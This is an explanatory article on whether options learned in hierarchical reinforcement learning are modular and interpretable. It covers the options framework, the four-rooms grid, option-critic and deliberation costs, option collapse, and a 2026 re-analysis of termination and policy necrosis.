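# Interpretability and modularity of learned options in hierarchical reinforcement learning

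## Options, and what modular and interpretable mean for them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent's behaviour into levels. A high-level policy chooses a course of action to follow for a while, and a low-level policy, usually called an option or skill, carries it out. The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* compares this to following a recipe, where the cook reads "cut 4 carrots into slices" and needs no instructions for holding the knife.

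A designer can write the options by hand, but much of the research concerns agents that learn their own. Learned options might be separate parts that a person could name, predict and reuse elsewhere, or they might be arbitrary pieces into which training happened to divide the behaviour.

### From actions to options

At each time step, the agent observes the environment's state, s, and picks an action, a. The environment then returns a numerical reward and a new state. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected return, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps late is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its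 policy. The value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and then follows its policy. Many algorithms estimate these values from experience and shift the policy towards actions with higher values.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended this one-step scheme to courses of action that can last many steps. Their option has three components: a start set I, containing the states in which the option may begin; an intra-option policy π, which chooses primitive actions while the option runs; and a termination function β, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state. In their example, an option for opening a door has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, a termination function that ends the option once the door is open, and a start set limited to states where a door is present.

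The policy over options, μ, picks one of the options whose start set contains the current state. The option's policy picks an action, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the option stops there with probability β(s′). Otherwise the option's policy picks another action and the test repeats. Once the option stops, μ picks again. A constant β of 0.1 gives options that last ten steps on average. Many later systems simplify this, for instance by letting every option start anywhere, or by running each one for a fixed number of steps instead of learning a termination function.

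A primitive action also fits the definition, as an option that always lasts exactly one step. Options therefore can never raise the best return an agent could reach in principle, and Sutton and colleagues say that primitive actions do just as well in the end. But options can change how fast an agent learns or plans. This matters for interpretability because, if the optimum is reachable without options, the task reward alone does not favor options of any particular shape, let alone options that a person can read.

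### One option in the four-rooms grid

The standard example is a square grid with walls that divide it into four rooms and four hallway cells that connect them. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) uses a 13-by-13 version with 104 free cells. The agent can move up, down, left or right. In the 1999 version by Sutton and colleagues, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three with probability 1/9, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Each room has two hallways, and Sutton and colleagues wrote eight options, one for reaching each hallway from each room it joins.

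For example, one option leads from the upper-left room to its eastern hallway. Its start set contains every cell in that room and the room's southern hallway. Its policy follows a shortest path to the eastern hallway while keeping the chance of accidentally entering the southern one low. Its termination function is 0 inside the room and 1 everywhere outside it, including in the hallways.

Suppose the agent stands in the top-left corner and μ picks this option. The agent heads for the eastern hallway. One time in three it slips, and the option selects the next action from wherever the agent landed, without a new decision by μ. When the agent enters the hallway, β is 1 and the option stops. μ can then pick either the option that crosses the upper-right room to its southern hallway or the one that goes back through the first room to its southern hallway.

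Options can speed up planning. Sutton and colleagues put the goal in a hallway and computed state values by repeated sweeps over the grid. With primitive actions, the region of correct values grew by one cell per sweep. With hallway options, every state in the rooms next to the goal had an accurate value after one sweep, and every state in the grid had one after two. But even good options suit some tasks better than others. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, the planner needed primitive actions as well, because the hallway options stop only in hallways.

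### Latent options, and why people hope to read them

The hallway options are easy to interpret because someone chose each one's purpose, such as reaching the eastern hallway, before writing its policy. Learned options usually start without a specified purpose. Training might begin with four policies numbered 0 to 3, or with one network that takes a code vector as an extra input. An option of this kind is latent, meaning that only its index or code identifies it, and its role, if it has one, emerges in training. *Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning* (2020) uses "latent" in its statistical sense and treats the option as a hidden variable to infer from the agent's behaviour.

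*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a long overview of the field, distinguishes several ways to identify an option. A goal, a program or a sentence has some meaning of its own, while an index has none. The overview notes that when a method infers an option's code from behaviour, it enforces only that different codes go with separable behaviour, which is much weaker than requiring each option to have a role. In the extreme case, the agent draws a new option after every step, and an option is then, as Liu and Jing put it, only a latent index refreshed at every state.

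One reason to expect options to be readable is that the framework lets people inspect them. Sutton and colleagues stressed that options are "no longer black boxes" but policies that one can examine and change. Another reason is that a few long decisions look easier to follow than thousands of short ones. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose joint forces mean little to an observer, while "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" mean a lot. They also compare options to functions in a software library, which a programmer can debug one at a time, but they note that not all hierarchical algorithms produce interpretable behaviour.

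Some experimental evidence suggests that higher-level parts help people analyse and predict an agent's behaviour. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) reports a study in which 108 people were taught the rules of a game similar to Zelda. Half then read descriptions of the agent's primitive actions, and half read descriptions of six capabilities that an algorithm had discovered. Both groups had to say which sequence would take the agent from a given start to a given end, and the capability group was more accurate. But that group had a written description of each capability, and a latent option doesn't come with one. The study supports the claim that high-level parts help once they have been put into words, but it doesn't establish whether learned options can be put into words.

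*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes the interpretability of two learned options as "obvious" in a task where a simulated hopping robot has to get past blocks of ice. One option hops when no block is near, and both are used over the ice. The options' roles are arguably less distinct than the paper suggests, since one of them is used both on and off the ice. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) write that options learned without guidance often overlap, or that the agent ends up using only one.

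### Distinct, used, modular, interpretable

The phrase "a readable part" combines at least four claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

Options are distinct if they behave differently. The usual test measures the distance between their policies. One simple choice is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no action in common. If one option goes left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, and another does the opposite, the distance is 0.4. Other distances, such as the Hellinger distance, also work. One then averages the distance over states, and the choice of states matters because two options can differ sharply in states the agent never visits.

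An option's usage share is the fraction of time steps during which it is active. If four options have shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent, the agent is in effect using only one of them. This is one form of the failure called option collapse, which *Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) already mentions as a known problem of learned hierarchies. Measuring the distance between policies will not detect it, because the three idle options can still be very different from one another. Equal shares do not prove much either, since four nearly identical options picked at random would each have a share of 25 per cent.

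Klissarov and colleagues define modularity as being able to reuse the solution to a subtask without caring how it was solved. Testing for it requires an intervention. One can remove an option and check whether the agent loses one identifiable ability and keeps the others, swap in a different option for the same job, or freeze an option and carry it over to a new task. For example, if one removes the option for the eastern hallway of the upper-left room, the agent loses one route, but the other seven options work as before.

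Options that each have their own network still need these tests, because work on modular neural networks in general suggests that separate parts don't always have separate functions. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) describes networks made of two sub-networks, with more or fewer connections between them. It scores their separation with a standard measure, Q, which would be 0.5 for two equal halves with no connections between them. At Q = 0.35 the halves showed little or no specialisation, and two of the three measures of specialisation barely changed until Q passed 0.49. The halves had to be almost completely disconnected before they reliably did different things.

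*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) measures collapse and specialisation separately, which distinguishes whether modules are used from whether they are specialised. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) divides modularity into specialisation, where different functions use different weights, and reuse, where the same function uses the same weights whenever it is needed. One of its tests required a network to perform addition twice, through separate inputs and outputs. Typical networks tended to specialise but not to reuse weights. For options, this means that passing a removal test is weak evidence of passing a transfer test, and vice versa.

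Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human. One test they propose is forward simulation, in which a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is right. They also accept formal proxies that involve no people, such as sparsity, but mainly when human experiments have already validated the proxy. None of the work discussed here validates distance between option policies in this way.

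In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) compare several things people could be asked to predict about an agent that acts over time. The next action is easy to check, but people can often guess it, and it explains little about a long run of behaviour. The overall goal is at the other extreme. Between them is the sub-goal, which is what the agent is trying to do over the next handful of steps and is the natural scale for an option. However, Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's "true" sub-goal. Designers specify the sub-goal of a hallway option, but researchers may have to label states by hand for a latent option, and those labels then partly reflect their own interpretation. Gyevnar and Towers also complain that researchers who involve people tend to ask how understandable an explanation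 felt, which records opinions rather than whether anyone can predict the agent.

Prediction tests are practical to run but harder to score. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), participants watched a ten-second clip of gameplay and chose among descriptions of what the agent would do next, with "I don't know" as one of the answers. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses the share of correct predictions over 20 trials, but its reasoning depends on a task where neither background knowledge nor visual intuition helps. The four-rooms grid doesn't meet that condition, because anyone who can see the goal will guess that the agent walks towards it. A fair test of options would need a comparison group that sees the same states without knowing which option is running.

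### Two options that disagree everywhere

Options can be completely distinct without being interpretable. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, suppose option A goes left on black cells and right on white ones, and option B does the reverse. They disagree in every cell, so the distance between them is 1 everywhere, the largest possible value.

If option A runs from a black cell, with no slips and no walls nearby, it steps left onto a white cell, then right, back to where it started, and repeats this forever. Option B does the same with the white cell on the right. Run alone, neither option takes the agent more than one cell from its start. But if the policy over options picks A on every black cell and B on every white cell, the agent walks steadily left, and with the opposite assignment it walks steadily right. Each option is active half the time, so the usage shares also look ideal.

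Yet neither option has a role of its own in the task. The agent goes left by switching between A and B in a particular pattern, not through either option alone. Removing B leaves the agent stuck, and a careless removal test might take this as evidence that B has a specific ability, but the agent needs B just as much for going right. If the board's colours are swapped, A does what B used to do.

A person who knows the colouring rule can predict A's next action perfectly but still could not say what A is for, so next-action prediction is a weak test of interpretability. The example can also be changed to make A hard to predict. A's action in each of the 104 free cells can instead be fixed by a coin toss, heads for left and tails for right, with B again doing the opposite. The distance is still 1 everywhere, and the policy over options can still walk left by picking, in each cell, whichever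 option goes that way. But now nobody can predict A without memorising 104 separate answers, whereas "go to the eastern hallway" covers a whole room.

The options learned for one of the maze tasks in *Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning* (2023) are markedly diverse, but the paper says they are not very interpretable.

### Entropy and mutual information

Many methods for learning options add a term from information theory to the training objective to try to make the options differ from one another or to get them used. Two quantities are enough to understand most of these terms.

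Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. If the agent picks between two options by tossing a fair coin, the entropy of its choice is 1 bit. If it picks one of them 90 per cent of the time, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, and if it always picks the same one, the entropy is 0. High entropy in the choice of options therefore means that the agent uses them about evenly, while high entropy in the choice of actions means that a policy stays close to random.

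Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the two hallway options of a room, and an observer sees only which hallway it reaches. Before looking, the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the option. If each option always reaches its own hallway, no uncertainty remains afterwards, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If each option ends in the wrong hallway 10 per cent of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If both options always led to the same hallway, the mutual information would be 0.

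How much an observer can learn about which option is running depends on what the observer sees, as the chessboard pair shows. If a coin toss chooses between A and B, and the agent is equally likely to start on a black or a white cell, an observer who sees the cell and the action can always identify the option, which is 1 bit of information. An observer who sees only the action learns nothing, because both options go left half the time. Comparing the agent's positions before and after two steps also reveals nothing, because both options return it to where it began. A training objective that rewards information about the option in each state's action would therefore give this useless pair the maximum score, while one that rewards information about the option in where the agent ends up after two steps would give it zero.

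## Option-critic: options learned from the task reward alone

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced option-critic, a method that trains every part of every option on the task reward. The designer chooses the number of options but supplies no subgoals, demonstrations or extra rewards. Every option may start in any state. Each option's policy and termination function start out with no particular purpose, and small updates shift them, along with the policy over options, towards a higher return. If the learned options are interpretable, that structure must have come from the task itself.

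### What an option is worth

The updates rely on estimates of several values. Q(s, o) is the expected return when option o is running in state s. V(s) is the expected return when the agent chooses afresh in s, so it is the average of Q(s, o) over the options, weighted by how often the policy over options, μ, picks each one. Q_U(s, o, a) is the value of taking action a in s while o is running. Finally, U(o, s′) is the value of arriving in s′ with o still running, before it is settled whether o stops there. They fit together as follows:

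Q(s, o) = Σₐ π_o(a|s) · Q_U(s, o, a)

Q_U(s, o, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) · U(o, s′)

U(o, s′) = (1 − β_o(s′)) · Q(s′, o) + β_o(s′) · V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward, and P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In the last line, the option either continues after reaching s′, which is worth Q(s′, o), or stops, which is worth V(s′). The critic is the part of the program that estimates these values.

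### The two gradients

A gradient gives the direction of change in a set of parameters that increases the return fastest. Option-critic uses one gradient for the options' policies and another for their termination functions.

For the policies, consider a small change to the parameters θ that set an option's action probabilities. It affects Q(s, o) directly, because moving probability towards an action with a higher Q_U raises the average in the first equation. It also affects Q(s, o) indirectly, because the option will behave differently in later states too, and this alters U. But the indirect effect has the same form as the direct one, only a step later. Expanding it again and again leaves a sum of direct effects, one for each combination of state and option that the agent passes through:

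Σ_{s,o} d(s, o) Σₐ [∂π_o(a|s)/∂θ] · Q_U(s, o, a)

The weight d(s, o) reflects how often the agent is in s with o running, and later visits count for less. In practice, the agent takes an action and then makes that action more probable in proportion to its estimated Q_U. If going left has a Q_U of 0.7 and going right has 0.5, the option's policy gradually shifts toward going left.

This is the standard policy gradient, with the running option treated as part of the state. Bacon and colleagues point out that methods with subgoals train each option on its own reward, such as one for reaching a hallway, and ignore how changing that option affects the rest of the agent. Option-critic instead trains each option on the whole agent's return. The options therefore learn to work together, but the formula has no term that compares them with one another or assigns any of them a particular subtask.

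For the termination functions, it helps to define the advantage A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′), which measures how much better it is to continue with o than to choose afresh. The third equation then becomes U(o, s′) = Q(s′, o) − β_o(s′) · A(s′, o). Raising β by a small amount changes U by that amount times −A. Adding up the same effect over later states gives the termination gradient, where ϑ stands for the parameters of the termination functions:

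−Σ_{s′,o} d(s′, o) · [∂β_o(s′)/∂ϑ] · A(s′, o)

The weight is again a count of visits, this time to each pair of a state and the option that was running when the agent arrived there. Training makes an option more likely to stop in states where continuing it is worth less than choosing again, and less likely to stop where continuing is worth more.

Suppose the agent arrives in a hallway while running an option worth 0.6, and the only other option is worth 0.8. If μ picks the better option 95 per cent of the time, V is 0.79 and the running option's advantage is −0.19. If the running option stops with probability 0.3, arriving is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.79, or 0.657. With a stopping probability of 0.4, arriving would be worth 0.676, so the update raises the probability.

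If the better option had been running, its advantage would have been only 0.01. The push towards stopping a poor option is therefore 19 times as strong as the push towards keeping a good one. If μ always picks the best option, V equals the highest option value, so no option can have a positive advantage and the update can raise termination probabilities but never lower them. Liu and Jing go much further in their re-analysis and conclude that the learned termination rule adds nothing to performance.

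### Many divisions, one return

The task reward depends on the state and the action, not on which option is running. Two agents that act identically therefore earn the same return, however they divide their actions among options.

An agent with four options can learn the best routes to a goal in the four-rooms grid and still divide them among its options in several ways. One option might contain all the routes while the other three go unused, or all four might contain the same routes. Each option might handle one room. Or each might move the agent in one direction, with μ selecting a new one at every step. All of these agents reach the goal equally fast and so get the same return, but only the division by rooms gives a person information that the primitive actions don't.

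If anything, the usual way of training favours copies. μ sometimes picks an option at random to explore. An option that can only handle one room wastes steps when it is picked in another, whereas an option that has learned all the routes does not.

Learning options from the task reward alone leads to option collapse. Kamat and Precup (2020) list three forms in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*: the options become primitive actions, one option learns to solve the entire task, or several options become very similar.

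Options shrink to single steps because the termination update favors stopping. Stopping lets the agent choose again, and if μ chooses well, this is never worse than continuing. Bacon and colleagues noticed that options became shorter during training and considered this expected, since primitive actions are enough to solve any task of this kind.

A single option takes over through a feedback loop. Early in training, one option is slightly better than the rest, perhaps by luck. The others then stop quickly and μ rarely picks them, so they are trained less and fall further behind. In Kamat and Precup's experiments with simulated robots, averaged over 20 runs, only one of option-critic's two options stayed in use. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025) show a path on which one option never terminates,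 and they note that such an agent is no different from one without options. They attribute this to poorly chosen settings, but the return does not depend on how the options divide the task, which suggests that the settings are only part of the cause.

Options become near copies because they all learn from the same return, often in the same states. This similarity shows up in the distance between their policies, which later researchers reported for option-critic, but not in how often each option is used.

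### Hallways, a moved goal and a submarine

Despite this, Bacon and colleagues found options that looked meaningful. In the four-rooms grid, they put the goal in the east doorway, started each episode in a random cell and gave a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. After 1,000 episodes, they moved the goal to a random cell in the lower-right room. On average over 350 runs, option-critic learned the original task about as fast as two agents that used only primitive actions, and it recovered faster than they did after the goal moved.

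Bacon and colleagues also mapped the termination probabilities for an agent with four options. The options were more likely to stop near doorways, which is where the hand-designed options in the 1999 version stopped. They report the same tendency with eight options, but without maps. Neither agent was given any information about doorways. Kamat and Precup repeated the experiment with four options and saw the same pattern, so it doesn't seem to be a fluke of one training run, although Precup worked on both papers.

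The pattern could also arise because the agent visits doorways often. Bacon and colleagues set all weights to zero at the start, which in their set-up means that every option initially stopped with probability 0.5 in every state. The termination update mostly raises this probability, and it acts only in states the agent visits. Every route between rooms goes through a doorway, so options might learn to stop there whether or not doorways are good places to switch options. The maps cannot separate these explanations. They also show where options stop but not what they do before stopping, and the paper has no corresponding maps of the four-rooms policies.

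The result after the goal moved is evidence of transfer, which is one part of modularity. But the old goal was at an entrance to the new goal's room, so most of the old routes remained useful. The agent also kept training all its options after the move. The result applies only to the options as a set. Freezing the options, or removing them one at a time, would have shown whether any single option had a reusable skill.

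In Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a target, Bacon and colleagues coloured a sample path by option, and all four options appeared in it. They add that in many successful runs the agent consistently used the "red" option near the goal. This observation is useful because it covers more than one path, but they do not give a count.

The example that comes closest to naming options is from Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine. Bacon and colleagues trained an agent with two options and describe the result as easy to interpret. Each option specialised in behaviour sequences that included either the up button or the down button. Their figure shows a typical switch, where the agent goes up under option 0 and then down under option 1. They note that an unrelated method, which finds options by partitioning a graph of the game's states, had produced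 options with a similar structure, which supports the idea that the split reflects something about the game.

"Up" and "down" describe button presses, though, and don't explain the purpose of moving the submarine up. The game has 18 actions, so even two options that split the play arbitrarily would probably differ in how often they used some of them, and an observer could name whichever difference stood out after training. A stronger test would have fixed the labels first and checked them on new games, or asked people to predict what each option would do next.

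The agents that scored well in the paper had eight options each. They played four Atari games and beat DQN, a well-known earlier agent without options, in three of them. Bacon and colleagues give learning curves for these agents. They also chart how often each option took each action in Seaquest, to show that a change to the training made the options less deterministic. They don't name the eight options or describe what any of them does. The two-option agent is therefore weak evidence of whether the high-scoring agents were interpretable, and a simple up/down split would leave six options unexplained.

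### Charging the agent for stopping

For the Atari games, Bacon and colleagues dealt with shrinking options by adding 0.01 to the advantage in the termination update. An option that was only slightly worse than the best one then tended to continue. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, gave this fix a justification, which they call the deliberation cost. They assume that following an option already chosen costs almost no computation, while choosing a new one takes effort. The agent should therefore maximise

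Q(s, o) − η · D(s, o)

averaged over starting states and options. D is the expected discounted sum of stopping charges, and η sets the price. The charge on arriving in s′ is γβ_o(s′), so the agent pays for stopping even if μ immediately picks the same option again. In the termination gradient, A becomes A + η.

In the hallway example, the poor option had an advantage of −0.19. Adding η = 0.01 raises this to −0.18, so the option still learns to stop. An option with an advantage of −0.005 would move to +0.005 and learn to continue. With η = 0.2, even the poor option would learn to continue, so too large an η keeps the agent following a bad option.

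The cost favours long options because they incur it less often. If an option continues with probability κ in every state, its discounted length is 1/(1 − γκ), so its average cost per step is (1 − γκ)η. This is η for an option that always stops after one step, and about 0.11η when κ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99.

The cost lengthened options. Without it, termination probabilities in four Atari games quickly rose to 100 per cent, so every option lasted a single step. Higher values of η lowered these probabilities, by amounts that varied between games because the effect of η depends on the scale of a game's scores. Harb and colleagues coloured the agent's path by option in Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. Without the cost, the agent picked a new option at every step, but with it each option covered a long stretch and usually ended at an intersection. Harb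 and colleagues conclude that these options were specialised and that the agent selected each one only in specific scenarios.

Ending options at intersections makes sense, because the player has a real choice there and little to decide in between. But this pattern reflects the maze's layout more than the behaviour of any particular option. To interpret the agent, an observer would also have to know which way each option turns and whether it does so consistently elsewhere in the maze. Harb and colleagues argue that longer options are easier to interpret because an option's identifier compresses a stretch of behaviour into one symbol, but this only helps an observer who knows what the symbol stands for.

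The cost had an erratic effect on scores. In Asterix, the score was 1,950 without the cost. With the version that counts future costs as well as the immediate one, the score rose to 8,700 at η = 0.025 but fell back to 2,450 at η = 0.030. In Hero, the same version scored 0 at η = 0.005, compared with 2,625 without any cost. Some of this variation may be noise, because the results table gives one score per setting and no spread across runs.

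More importantly, the deliberation cost does not discourage the other forms of collapse. It penalizes two nearly identical options that each run for a long time no more than two different options that run equally long, and an agent with one option that never stops incurs no penalty. Among all the ways of dividing the task that earn the same reward, the deliberation cost therefore favours having one option do everything.

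Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, compared several kinds of cost in four rooms. Their agents had four options and trained for 5,000 episodes, with ten runs per method, and every agent reached the goal in every test episode. The "falling" cost in the table shrinks the longer an option lasts. The "value-gap" cost, which they propose, is the value of the running option minus that of its best alternative, or zero if an alternative is at least as good.

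| Cost of stopping | Steps per option | Stops per episode | Switches to a different option | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 17.11 | 7.41 | 26.56 |
| Fixed, η = 0.005 | 1.73 | 18.45 | 10.30 | 32.99 |
| Fixed, η = 0.01 | 2.33 | 11.47 | 5.15 | 30.23 |
| Falling | 27.28 | 1.55 | 1.02 | 68.67 |
| Value-gap | 2.99 | 6.72 | 4.95 | 19.11 |

Plain option-critic's options lasted about one and a half steps in a grid where each room is roughly five cells across. They seem too short to carry the agent from one hallway to the next, although the settings differed from those used in 2016. More than half the time an option ended, the agent picked the same one again. With the falling deliberation cost, the agent switched options only about once per episode, so the options looked properly extended, but it took more than twice as long to reach the goal. The value-gap cost produced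 the shortest paths, with options that lasted only three steps. Option length, which the deliberation cost controls, is therefore a poor measure of how good the options are. Ammoura and colleagues also state that their results are not evidence that the options specialised semantically.

They first considered letting the agent learn the cost by maximising its return after charges, but showed that this drives the cost to zero, because every charge lowers the return. They therefore had to train the cost towards a separate target. This means that a preference for lasting options has to come from outside the return, just as a preference for distinct options does.

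Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) observe that most methods stop an option when another has a better value. In *The Termination Critic*, they instead train termination to make the option easy to describe compactly. In the form given by Klissarov and colleagues, the objective minimises the entropy of the state in which an option ends, so an option that always ends in the same hallway would score best. The objective targets where the option leads, which a person could use, but it no longer relies on the task reward alone.

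### The hopping robot and the ice

*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* tested options with the deliberation cost on a task built to suit them. The standard tasks reward little besides moving fast in one direction and have no obvious parts, so the researchers put slippery blocks in the path of a standard simulated one-legged hopping robot. The robot could jump over the blocks or slide across them. The researchers compared agents with two options to agents without options, over 12 training runs of a million steps each. A score of about 1,200 meant the robot had learned to get past the blocks, and only the agent with options reached it.

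The score is better supported than the description of the two options' roles. That description comes from watching videos, and because both options are active on the ice, an observer can't use it to determine which one is running there or what each contributes.

On the standard tasks, the same method instead learned one option that the agent used only to get the robot moving at the start of the episode, and another that did the rest. Both options are easy to label, but the second covers nearly the whole task, so the agent has in effect collapsed to one option despite the deliberation cost. Agents with options still outperformed those without on most tasks, so a better score does not show that the options divide the task usefully either.

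### Does interpretability emerge naturally?

In their 2025 overview, Klissarov and colleagues write that a particular highlight of this line of work is that interpretability "naturally emerges" when options learn directly from environment rewards. As evidence they cite the terminations at bottleneck states such as doorways and findings from three later papers, including the Amidar and ice-block studies. Klissarov and Precup are both authors of the overview, and at least one of them worked on each of these two studies and on the original paper.

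The claim is partly right, because patterns that a person can recognise appeared in several quite different tasks without anyone designing them in. The four-rooms task gives the clearest evidence, since the reward was the only source of structure there and the pattern appeared again in a second experiment.

Other experiments supplemented the task reward. The 2016 Atari agents were trained with the 0.01 margin and a penalty on policies that became too deterministic, and the Amidar and ice-block agents were trained with a deliberation cost. Harb and colleagues also trained an Amidar agent without the deliberation cost, so its terminations depended on the task reward alone. Its options changed at every step, which made them unreadable, unlike those of the agent trained with the cost.

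Most of the evidence also comes from researchers training an agent, looking at a path or a video, and describing what they saw. The papers don't report how many of the trained agents showed the up/down split, the stops at intersections or the hop-and-cross pattern. The published pictures could look the same even if only one run in ten produced readable options. In these studies, no one outside the team tried to name an option or predict its behaviour, and no one removed an option to see what the agent lost.

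In the same part of the overview, Klissarov and colleagues describe options that last a single step and agents that only ever use one option, and they say that finding a general remedy is an open problem. Both accounts can be true if readable options emerge in some tasks and runs and collapse in others. But then "naturally" is too strong, and it would be more useful to know how often readable options emerge and in which tasks. The ice-block study suggests part of an answer, since its options looked readable in the environment with an obvious division and fell into disuse in the environments without one.

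## A 2026 test of why adding options helps

Option-critic agents tend to perform better when they have more options. This may be because each option handles a different part of the task, which would also make the options easier to interpret. But as Liu and Jing point out in their re-analysis, adding options also gives the agent more behaviours that can last many steps, more separate policies to train, and more choices for the policy over options to make. A graph of performance against the number of options does not separate the effects of these changes.

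Liu and Jing therefore trained agents with one, two, four and eight options. They separately varied whether options could last longer than one step and whether the options' policies tried random actions during training. Most of the experiments used the four-rooms grid with the goal in the east doorway and the learning settings of the original study. In the simplest version, every move worked as intended. In four others, moves sometimes sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell or to a random cell anywhere on the grid. Some agents received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Others lost 1 point per step, so their best policy was to take the shortest path. Each condition had 350 training runs of 1,000 episodes.

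For the main comparisons, Liu and Jing froze each agent after training and switched off random actions inside its options, but the policy over options still chose at random 10 per cent of the time. They then calculated exactly how many steps the agent would need on average from a random starting cell, counting at most 1,000.

### Stopping after every step

Liu and Jing studied the rule that option-critic's termination update leads towards. Under this rule, an option continues only if its value Q(s, o) is strictly higher than V(s), the value of choosing again.

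If the agent always picks the option with the highest estimate and uses the same estimates to decide when to stop, no option's value can exceed V(s), so the rule stops every option at every step. If the running option still has the highest estimate, the agent picks it again.

The two agents can differ if they explore, which means sometimes picking an option with a lower estimate in case it is better than it looks. Liu and Jing give an example with two options. The good one gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while the bad one always gives 1/2. Each option has two actions, and the agent tries each action once. With probability 1/16, both tries of the good option give 0, so its estimate is 0 and the bad option's is 1/2. An agent that adds a bonus for rarely tried options will soon propose the good option again. But the stopping rule ignores the bonus, so the bad option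 keeps running because its estimate is higher. The agent never tries the good option again, so the good option's estimate stays at 0.

Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with always making the best choice. In this example, the learned rule's average regret after T steps is at least (T − 2)/64, which grows linearly. The regret of always stopping is at most about 64 ln T + 2, which grows logarithmically. After a million steps, the lower bound for the learned rule is about 15,600, and the upper bound for always stopping is about 886.

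The bounds in the proof cross only after about 44,000 steps, so they don't establish a difference in shorter runs. The proof also assumes a particular exploration bonus, whereas option-critic explores by occasionally picking options at random. Liu and Jing give an opposite example, in which the agent is already running the better option and always stopping makes it waste steps on the worse one. Their result rules out a general guarantee for the learned rule, but the rule can still help in some cases. The result is also consistent with the 1999 proof by Sutton and colleagues that interrupting an option improves the agent whenever a better choice exists, because that proof assumes exact values and a fixed policy over options.

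To test the rule in practice, Liu and Jing forced every option to stop after one step. Adding options still helped, so the benefit in this test did not depend on long-lasting behaviour. With the step cost, agents with learned termination needed 962, 821, 377 and 117 steps as the number of options rose from one to eight. Agents whose options always stopped after one step needed 963, 822, 384 and 122. The differences were within the noise at every option count.

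The results with the goal reward are less consistent. In Liu and Jing's comparison of the last 100 training episodes, learned termination shortened episodes by 12 to 24 per cent with two options, made little difference with four, and lengthened them by 11 to 37 per cent with eight. The claim that learned termination "contributes nothing" is therefore too strong for agents with two options. But learned termination cannot explain why eight options do better than two, because it made agents with eight options worse.

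### States that stop learning

Liu and Jing traced the poor performance of single-option agents to how an option's policy learns. The policy stores a preference for each action in each cell and divides these preferences by a setting called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Bacon and colleagues set the temperature to 0.001 in this grid. Together with a learning rate of 0.25, this temperature multiplies every estimated advantage of an action by 250.

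If all four actions start with a probability of 25 per cent and the agent tries one that looks 0.008 better than the option's average, a single update raises that action's probability to 71 per cent. If the action looks 0.032 better, the update raises its probability to about 99.9 per cent, and the agent will then try another action in that cell only about once in 1,000 visits. Repeating the favoured action hardly changes these probabilities, because the update shrinks as the action's probability approaches 1. Which action becomes favoured is close to arbitrary, because early value estimates are poor.

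Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes the same problem more generally: once a policy of this kind strongly favours a poor action, it can take exponentially long to escape.

With the step cost, the best actions in a cell are those that bring the agent closer to the goal, and an option is necrotic there if its preferred action is not one of them. Of the 103 cells other than the goal, 65 have two best actions. For the goal reward, Liu and Jing calculated the best actions from the exact values and called an option necrotic in a cell if it chose them with a total probability below 1 per cent. A typical option was necrotic in about 59 per cent of cells with the step cost and about half with the goal reward.

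If a lack of exploration causes necrosis, random actions should repair it. Liu and Jing trained agents on the goal reward for 500 episodes without random actions inside the options, then split each agent into two copies. One copy continued training as before, while the other trained with a random action 10 per cent of the time. They evaluated both without these random actions, so any difference came from what the agents had learned. The repaired single-option agents needed 156 steps ten episodes after the split and 55 by the end, compared with 307 for the copies that continued as before. All 350 repaired agents improved.

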